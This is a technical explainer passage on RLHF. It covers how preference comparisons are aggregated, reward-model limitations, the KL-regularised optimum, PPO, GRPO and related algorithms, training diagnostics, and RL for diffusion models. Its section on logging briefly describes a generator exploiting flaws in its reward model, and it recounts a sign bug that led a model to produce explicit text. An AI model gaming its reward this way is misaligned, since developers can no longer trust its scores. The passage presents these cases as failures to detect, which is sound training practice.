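Most raters prefer A to both B and C, and A has by far the highest average benefit. But B wins every comparison with C, which raises its average win rate above A's. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A and predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have scored higher. The raters who prefer A could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40%.

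No other way of processing the comparisons can fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always determine how outputs rank by average benefit, because a choice does not show how much the person cares. They also show that if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every output, the fitted scores do rank outputs by average benefit.

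### How much benefit can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can be. It assumes that each output $x$ gives each person a benefit $u_x$ between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u_x-u_y))$. The larger $k$ is, the more reliably people choose the output that benefits them more. A method's distortion is the highest average benefit any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

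If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

Suppose that people choose a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time, so $k$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. The loss arises, for example, when 19% of people get a benefit of 1 from output A and nothing from any other. The other 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other output. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but it chooses A 99% of the time, which is 49 percentage points above an even split, while the second group chooses against A 61% of the time, which is 11 points above. Weighted by group size, these margins nearly cancel, so every pair of outputs ends up almost tied, although A's average benefit is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08.

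Nash learning achieves the best possible bound, with or without a limit on KL divergence from the reference model. Without that limit, a fitted reward's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 5.5 in this example, but with the limit it can grow exponentially with $k$.

The exponential case needs an unusual dataset, in which nearly all the comparisons involve an output that the reference model almost never produces. The fit is therefore accurate for that output but poor for the two outputs the generator can realistically choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared outputs come from the reference model, which is closer to how InstructGPT's developers collected most of their data.

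### Is one score close enough?

One argument for a single score is that it takes less computation. A reward model can rank 16 replies by processing each one once, while a model that compares two at a time has 120 pairs to process. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues accept that human preferences are often intransitive and treat the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation. Their data pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that contradict carefully checked ones. This works well for labeling mistakes, but it may also remove real disagreement.

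Direct counts of cycles in ordinary human preference data are hard to find, partly because counting them requires many people to judge all three pairs among the same three outputs. Most pairs have only one label, and a single labeller's ranking cannot contain a cycle.

The theoretical evidence on preference cycles is less alarming than it sounds. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if people's preferences are random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of replies grows. But in one case, the proof guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only at about 6,400 replies, and a cycle among poor replies does no harm if a better reply beats them all. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases from UltraFeedback by changing the rating criterion from pair to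 pair, so these counts don't measure how common cycles are.

Some trained models have win rates that no single score can reproduce. In Munos and colleagues' tests, the RLHF model beat the SFT model 99.0% of the time and the best Nash-MD model beat it 98.2% of the time, yet the Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model head to head. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Munos and colleagues' results also contain a cycle. The RLHF model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat a model trained with another Nash algorithm 51.2% of the time, and that model beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. But margins this narrow may be due to chance. In both studies, a language model made the judgements.

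In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that combines an ordinary score with a cyclic part. In its simplest form, the cyclic part places each reply on a circle, and a reply beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. Three replies spaced evenly round the circle reproduce the three-rater cycle. On RewardBench 2, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the ordinary score alone reached 70.10, the best purely circular model 70.08 and the combination 70.95. Most of this benchmark compares a correct reply with wrong ones, so the labels contain no cycles and the small gain must have another cause.

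The difference was larger after training. Gemma 2 9B started with a win rate of 38.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training it using SPPO with a single ordinary score raised the win rate to 48.8%, about three quarters of the improvement from using the combined model with a modified version of SPPO, which raised it to 52.2%.

There is better evidence that preferences split by context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to predict a mean score and a spread for each reply. The reply accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when they mixed the two. This drop revealed the conflict between the two datasets, even though the training data didn't label which dataset each comparison came from.

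### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Result for the three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised rewards | Several choices from each person, or facts about them | Each gets their first choice |
| A distribution over rewards | Ordinary preference pairs | If it predicts a mean and a spread, the same mean for all three outputs |
| An explicit voting rule | A separate reward for each group | Depends on the rule |
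| Game-based training | A preference model and sampled opponents | An equal mixture |

Personalisation is the most complete remedy when people's preferences differ but each person's are consistent. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended it to overlapping groups. Training separately for every combination of ten groups could mean solving 1,024 learning problems. Their algorithm instead trains one policy that takes the user's groups into account. It uses a single comparison per person and, in the long run, achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once.

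They tested it on comparisons simulated from human ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a Nash policy shared by everyone. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case, though choosing a coffee is much simpler than choosing between chatbot replies. The system also needs a record of each user's groups, and small groups require more data. Personalisation cannot settle disagreements about replies that affect other people, such as instructions for making a weapon.

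A distribution over rewards can be learned without information about the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to score replies cautiously, by the bottom 1% of the predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without cautious scoring, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the benefit came from using the spread to score cautiously.

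A voting rule makes the trade-off between groups explicit. Gölz and colleagues mention one called max-min, which fits a reward for each group and maximises the benefit to the worst-off group. In the Pell Grant example, a model following this rule would mention the grant only 9% of the time, giving both groups an expected benefit of 0.91. Always mentioning the grant would give an average benefit of 2 but nothing to high-income users. Neither policy is a statistical error, so developers have to decide which kind of fairness they want.

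Game-based training has the best worst-case guarantee for a policy that treats everyone alike, and it can represent cyclic preferences. But it takes more computation than scoring each reply once, and its advantage on language models is modest and was measured by AI judges. For a general assistant, an ordinary reward model is still a reasonable default, as long as developers check for groups of users it serves badly.

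## Optimising a language model against the reward

Once developers have a reward model, they train the generator to score well on it without moving too far from the reference model. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

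This objective has an exact solution. Nobody can compute it for a full-sized language model, but it shows what training is meant to approximate and what $\beta$ does.

### The exact solution

Writing the divergence as a sum over replies gives

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

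$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, makes them one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

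$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and the divergence in it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose that only three replies are possible:

| | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, $\beta=1$ | Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Reply 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
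| Reply 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

With $\beta=1$, the third reply's weight is $0.1\times e^2$, or 0.74. The three weights add up to 2.15, so the third reply has a probability of 34%. With $\beta=0.1$, its probability would be 99.99%. A reply that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

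Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that the original model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1.

The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. For 24-token continuations and a reward computed by a program, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. A small GPT-2 model trained on 2 million continuations achieved clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate took too much computation because the reference model almost never produced the continuations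 with the largest weights.

### The policy gradient

Training instead improves the policy in small steps. Write $R(y)$ for the reward after the KL penalty, and $\theta$ for the generator's weights. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an average over sampled replies:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

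The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it adds only $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Training can therefore treat $R$ as a constant, without differentiating the reward model.

The update makes each sampled reply more probable in proportion to its score, or less probable if the score is negative. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update acts on every token.

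This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If all the scores are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled reply, including the bad ones, and the good replies gain only because they are pushed harder. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward fixes this. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled reply, the average gradient stays the same, since $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla 1=0$.

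In an example with no penalty, the three replies have rewards of 10, 11 and 12, and the simplified generator has one adjustable number per reply. The gradient for the third reply's number averages 0.15 with or without a baseline. An estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of 3.55 without a baseline and 0.40 with a baseline of 10.5, the average reward. The same precision without the baseline would take about 78 times as many samples.

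The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, an estimate of how much better a reply or token was than usual. The main algorithms differ in how they estimate it and in how they limit the size of each update.

### PPO

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, was the standard algorithm in early RLHF. Its baseline comes from the value model, which predicts the final reward at every token. PPO works token by token, so it first spreads the reward over the reply:

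$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{at the last token}\\0&\text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Every token pays its own share of the KL penalty, and the reward model's score arrives at the end. The value model then helps to assign credit. If $V_t$ is its prediction just before token $t$, the surprise at that token is $\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$, with $V$ taken as zero after the last token. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards, counting later ones for less:

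$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

This formula is generalised advantage estimation, usually with $\lambda=0.95$. In a made-up example, a three-token reply gets a final score of 0.5 with no KL penalty, and the value model's predictions are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.4. The surprises are 0.2, −0.8 and 0.1, and the advantages are −0.47, −0.71 and 0.10. The second token has the lowest advantage because the prediction fell from 1.2 to 0.4 after it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would rely entirely on the value model's predictions, while setting it to 1 would use the actual outcome, which is noisier but avoids the value model's errors.

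Generating rollouts is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the generator has changed, and PPO corrects for that with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. It maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when it was sampled. If its advantage is positive, the updates raise the probability until it reaches 12%, where the gradient for that token becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, they lower it until the gradient becomes zero at 8%. Clipping never blocks updates that correct a move in the wrong direction, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 7% still gets its full gradient.

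Clipping limits how far the generator moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it ends up from the reference model over the whole run. With a single gradient step per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. Lambert notes in his textbook that many language-model projects train this way and so rely on the KL penalty alone. Other projects reuse each batch. Tülu 3 made four passes over each batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

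PPO's main drawback is the memory it needs to hold the generator, reference model, reward model and value model at once. If each has 7 billion parameters, Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that the weights alone take about 56 GB. The generator and value model also need memory for gradients and optimiser data. The value model can also destabilise training if its early predictions are poor. For this reason, InstructGPT and Tülu 3 initialised it from the reward model, and some teams train it for a while before updating the generator.

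### Baselines from other replies

If the generator writes several replies to each prompt, their scores can supply the baseline, so no value model is needed. REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, needs only some baseline. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued for REINFORCE-style training in RLHF. The leave-one-out version, RLOO, compares each reply's score with the average score of the others. Leaving out the reply's own score keeps the baseline independent of that reply, so the gradient remains correct on average.

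GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

For four replies with invented scores, averaging 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.94, the two methods give:

| Reply | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
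| A | 0.5 | 1.83 | −1.33 | −1.07 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.67 | −0.67 | −0.53 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Both methods make D more probable and A and B less probable, and both give every token in a reply the same advantage. Apart from the division, their advantages differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 here.

If the four scores were ten times closer together (1.40, 1.45, 1.50 and 1.65), the RLOO advantages would shrink tenfold, but the division would keep the GRPO ones the same. GRPO can therefore learn from a reward model that ranks replies correctly but scores them too close together. However, it also magnifies gaps that are only noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes its advantages equivalent to RLOO's.

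GRPO otherwise uses PPO's clipped ratios. It usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the score. Because GRPO rescales the scores but not the penalty, its $\beta$ is not quite the $\beta$ of the exact solution. The effective strength of the penalty is $\beta$ times the spread of scores in the group, so the penalty is weaker on prompts where the replies get similar scores.

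Unlike PPO, both methods need several rollouts per prompt, cannot identify which part of a reply led to its score, and get no training signal from a prompt whose replies all score the same.

#### Averaging over tokens

Developers have to decide how much each token in a reply should count towards the loss. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each reply first, so each token in a 5-token reply counts for 1/5 and each token in a 10-token reply for 1/10. A long bad reply therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short bad one, which can teach the model to produce longer replies when its answers are bad. Among good replies, this averaging favours short ones.

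Averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch weights tokens equally but gives long replies more total influence. Dr. GRPO divides each reply's total loss by a fixed number, the maximum length, which also weights tokens equally and does not depend on what else is in the batch. If replies grow or shrink for no clear reason, the cause may be how the loss is normalised, as well as the reward model.

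### GSPO and CISPO

Recent variants address problems with the per-token ratio. These problems are worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that differences between training and inference in such models can make the ratios fluctuate wildly under GRPO.

GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), uses a single ratio for each reply, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

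$$\rho_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. The correction now applies to the whole reply, which is also what the reward model scores. One erratic token has little effect on the mean, so the clipping range must be far narrower. Lambert's textbook lists GSPO's bounds as 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 for PPO. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the probability of the whole reply can rise by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches the upper bound.

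*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, introduced CISPO, which keeps a ratio for each token. PPO and GRPO drop a token from the update once its ratio leaves the allowed range, which can exclude rare but important tokens, such as the word that begins a correction. CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient, so every token still contributes. If a useful token's probability triples from 1% to 3%, PPO with an upper limit of 1.2 stops raising it at 1.2%, while CISPO with a cap of 2 still raises it, with a weight of 2 instead of 3.

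In the MiniMax team's own test, CISPO matched DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in half as many training steps. The test used one 32-billion-parameter model and competition mathematics, so it is weak evidence about training on human preferences.

### Choosing an algorithm

| Algorithm | Baseline | Limit on each update | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Other replies to the prompt | None | 3 |
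| PPO | Value model, for each token | Clipping per token | 4 |
| GRPO | Group mean, divided by the spread | Clipping per token | 3 |
| GSPO | As GRPO | Clipping per reply | 3 |
| CISPO | As GRPO | Capped weight per token | 3 |

RLOO is a good choice for ordinary chat replies when developers take one gradient step per batch, because it has the fewest parts that can go wrong. PPO is worth the memory it uses if the contribution of individual tokens matters and the team can train a reliable value model. GRPO suits tasks where sampling many replies takes little compute and some replies succeed while others fail, which is why its use spread with reasoning models.

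*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a practical default in large-scale training. GSPO has become a common alternative for large mixture-of-experts models and long agent tasks. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model that uses tools, adopts GSPO partly because it suits mixture-of-experts models. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training agents on a sequence of tasks. However, *Each Prompt Matters* reproduced GSPO's results but found that treating all tokens alike limited efficiency, and proposed separate ratios for groups of tokens.

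Much of this work concerns long reasoning and agent tasks, often with verifiable rewards. The advantage of the newer methods is less certain for RLHF on shorter replies. Rufus-Air, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained with plain GRPO in its RLHF stage. The choice of algorithm probably matters less than the prompts and the reward model, and Lambert also ranks data as the largest factor in success in his textbook.

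### One training run, step by step

Ziegler and colleagues published nearly complete settings for their PPO runs. For the vivid-description task, they trained GPT-2 as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens.
2. Have the generator write a 24-token continuation of each, and store the probability of every token.
3. Score the continuations with the reward model. Any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 gets a fixed score of −1 instead.
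4. Run the reference model on the same text and subtract the KL penalty.
5. Estimate the advantages with the value function.
6. Take four gradient steps on the whole batch, using PPO's clipped objective and a learning rate of $1.41\times10^{-5}$.
7. Adjust $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence near 6.
8. Discard the batch and start again with new excerpts, until the generator has written 2 million continuations.

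That comes to about 1,950 batches and 7,800 gradient steps.

Step 7 adjusts $\beta$ because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. The controller calculates the divergence's error as a fraction of its target, limits that fraction to between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes $\beta$ by a tenth of the result, in proportion to its current value. If the target is 6 and the divergence is 9, the error of 50% is limited to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. For summarisation, the team fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

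Most systems cut off replies at a maximum length, and a reward model trained on finished replies can score truncated ones unpredictably. The fixed score of −1 in step 3 addresses this problem. Lambert's textbook recommends scoring only replies that end properly and penalising the rest.

Typical settings have since changed somewhat:

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive text | Lambert's typical range for PPO |
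|---|---|---|
| Prompts per batch | 1,024 | 256 to 1,024 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Learning rate | $1.41\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| $\beta$ | Adjusted during training | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Lambert considers a larger batch one of the cheapest ways to stabilise training, because averaging over more rollouts makes the gradient less noisy.

### What to log

Developers should record at least the reward, the KL divergence, the reply length, the entropy and a held-out score. Entropy measures how varied the generator's next-token choices are, and is zero if the generator always makes the same choice. The held-out score should come from something other than the reward model used in training, such as a benchmark, a different reward model or human comparisons. Otherwise it can show whether the generator has memorised prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit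 flaws in the reward model.

The patterns are more informative in combination:

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Reward and held-out score rise, KL divergence grows slowly | Training is working |
| Reward rises, held-out score stalls or falls | The generator is exploiting the reward model |
| Reward and length rise together without levelling off | The reward model favours long replies |
| KL divergence jumps | The updates are too large, or the generator has just found an exploit |
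| Reward and KL divergence both stay flat | The learning rate is too low, $\beta$ is too high, or the replies all score alike |
| Entropy falls quickly towards zero | The generator is collapsing onto a few replies |
| Entropy rises sharply | The outputs are becoming random |
| Clipping affects more than half of the tokens | The generator is changing too fast within each batch |

Entropy should normally fall slowly, since training concentrates probability on better replies. A rapid fall is a particular problem for GRPO, because near-identical replies get near-identical scores. Lambert considers it healthy for 5% to 30% of tokens to be clipped, although 0% is normal with one gradient step per batch.

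Fixed thresholds for the KL divergence are less useful. Lambert suggests that a rise to between 2 and 5 is healthy and anything above 10 is a warning, but Ziegler and colleagues deliberately aimed for 10 in a task that rewarded positive sentiment. When developers measure the divergence for a whole reply, they also sum it over tokens, so 10 is a large change for a 24-token reply and a small one for a 2,000-token reply.

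Of the training curves, the reward is the least trustworthy on its own. In one of Verma's runs, it rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and accuracy diverge, Verma recommends checking the separate components of the reward and the model's behaviour. With a single reward model, that means reading samples from several points in the run.

### When the code is wrong

Programming mistakes in reinforcement learning often produce no error message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the best-known example, from Ziegler and colleagues' project. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, because the generator would also have been rewarded for moving away from the reference model. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too, so training still favoured natural language.

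The generator was in effect maximising $-r-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, whose solution is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{-r/\beta}$. In the three-reply example with $\beta=1$, the worst reply would rise from 60% to 83%. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to continue every opening, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text. The team was asleep during the run and found the problem after training had finished.

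A falling KL penalty or broken grammar would not have given this bug away. Reading a few samples during training would have, and so would a test before training that sends one good and one bad reply through the complete reward code. Lambert lists several quieter faults:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The loss includes the prompt's tokens | The model trains on text it did not write |
| The score goes to the last position in the batch instead of the reply's last token | Replies shorter than the longest one lose their reward |
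| The code uses stored probabilities as the current ones | The ratio stays near 1 and clipping never starts |
| All replies in a GRPO group score the same | Division by zero, unless the code adds a small constant |
| The loss includes padding, the filler after short replies | The model trains on meaningless tokens |

#### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Most large projects generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give a token slightly different probabilities, because they round numbers and divide the work among processors differently. If the probabilities differed by 0.1% in the same direction on each of 2,000 tokens, the probability of the whole reply would differ by a factor of 7.4. In practice the differences partly cancel, but the mismatch still affects long replies more than short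 ones.

Many systems also generate replies and train at the same time to keep all the processors busy, so some replies come from older versions of the model. Both effects violate the policy gradient's assumption that the current version generated every reply.

A common correction multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the training program's probability to the sampling program's, capped, often at 2, so that no token dominates. *Thomson* instead records the probabilities during sampling and uses them as the old probabilities in GSPO's ratio. This works even when one rollout batch comes from several versions of the model, though *Thomson* also limits how many versions behind a rollout may be. The disadvantage, according to Lambert's textbook, is that the ratios no longer start at exactly 1, so clipping acts on a noisier quantity.

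Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin published in 2026, removes a different error. A baseline is harmless only because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero, and that is no longer true when a different distribution supplies the samples. Suppose the training program gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, while the sampling program gives them 60% and 40%. If both tokens are equally good but the average advantage is positive, the updates will still favour the first, simply because it appears more often. Score centering subtracts this average push, which depends only on the two sets of probabilities:

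$$A\left(\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t)-\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{sample}}(v)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(v)\right)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Storing every probability would take a lot of space, so in practice the sampling program records only those of the most likely tokens, and the method approximates the rest. According to Lambert's textbook, many leading laboratories use the method without publicising it.

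Developers can detect a mismatch before they need any of this. If the rollouts come from the current weights, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities should be 1 for every token before the first gradient step. Verma recommends a similar comparison after any change that speeds up sampling, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

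## Optimising an image generator against the reward

Developers of image generators want the same thing as developers of language models, which is a high score without much drift from the reference model. But a policy gradient needs the probability of each output, and nobody can compute that for a finished picture. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A diffusion model could have reached the same picture along countless denoising paths, so the picture's probability is an integral over all of them:

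$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\ldots,x_T\mid c)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, $x_0$ is the finished picture and $c$ is the prompt. The reward model scores only the finished picture, after perhaps 50 denoising steps, so the score doesn't show which steps helped.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Two papers from 2023, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues), set out the same solution. Their samplers added a little random noise at every step. The network computed a mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler drew the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution around it:

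$$\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\,\sigma_t^2I\big),\qquad \log\pi=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

Each step therefore has an exact probability, even though the finished picture does not. If each step counts as an action and the reward comes at the end, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb E\left[A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

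where $A$ is the advantage, the picture's score relative to other pictures for that prompt. Suppose that for one pixel the mean is 0.50 and the sampler happens to draw 0.58. If the finished picture scores above average, the update moves the mean towards 0.58, and if it scores below average, the update moves the mean away.

Every random deviation in a good picture gets the same credit, including those that made the picture worse. Useful deviations are reinforced more than harmful ones only on average over many pictures, so the gradient is noisy.

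Black and colleagues called their version denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a reward model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of the aesthetic quality of pictures. In each round, they generated 256 pictures and made four gradient updates, with PPO's clipping range set to 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2. Training on 50,000 pictures took about four hours on a v4-64 pod of Google's TPU chips. After 20,000 pictures, the average score for the prompt "wolf" had risen from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale of 1 to 10. The model had also switched from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, probably because most of the pictures people had rated highest were artworks.

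DDPO also achieved a higher reward than Lee and colleagues' method, which weighted the ordinary training loss by each picture's score. That loss is only a bound on the picture's log-probability, so the method maximises the reward very approximately. DDPO's reward was still higher when Black and colleagues repeated the weighted training on fresh pictures.

Training on many prompts at once helped the model with the hard ones. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce. The model improved on it because it was also learning from prompts with other animals and activities.

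Fan and colleagues added a KL penalty. The divergence between the finished pictures of two models is as hard to compute as their probabilities, but it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. When both models use the same noise, each of those has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

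If the two means were a tenth of $\sigma_t$ apart at each of 50 steps, the bound would be 0.25. DPOK penalises this sum, though to save computation it ignores how earlier steps affect later penalties.

In their main multi-prompt test, Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 104 MS-COCO captions, with ImageReward as the reward and 50,000 generated images. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed (5.39 to 5.43). Both scores were measured on the training captions, so they don't show how well the gain carried over to new captions. In another run, the original model produced images related to the whiskey brand for the prompt "Four roses", while the tuned model produced flowers.

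It is less clear how much the penalty mattered. In a test on one prompt, Fan and colleagues found that training without it could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. But Black and colleagues' method, which used no penalty, scored higher than DPOK on all four of DPOK's single-prompt tests, although its aesthetic score on one test began to fall within 25,000 pictures.

These results are dated because both base models are several generations old. Most current methods still treat denoising steps as actions.

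### Following the reward model's gradient

A reward model built as a neural network can also supply a gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. Backpropagation can carry this gradient through the sampler to the generator's weights. For a flow model whose step $i$ has length $\Delta t_i$,

$$\nabla_\theta r(x)=\sum_i\Delta t_i\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial x_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x)$$

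where $x$ is the finished picture and $x_i$ the picture before step $i$. This makes far better use of each picture than a policy gradient, which receives a single number and has to discover by trial which changes helped.

Computing this gradient takes a lot of memory. The factor $\partial x/\partial x_{i+1}$ is a product with one term for every later step, so the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every network evaluation (40 evaluations for a 40-step sampler). A long product can also become numerically unstable. Fan and colleagues chose a policy gradient for both reasons.

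Two methods from 2023 reduce the memory needed by training on only part of the run. According to McAllister and colleagues, ReFL applies the reward gradient at one randomly chosen step and DRaFT applies it at the last few. Leaving out the earlier steps limits how much training can change the layout, which forms long before the last steps, when mostly detail is settled. Developers can also save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer.

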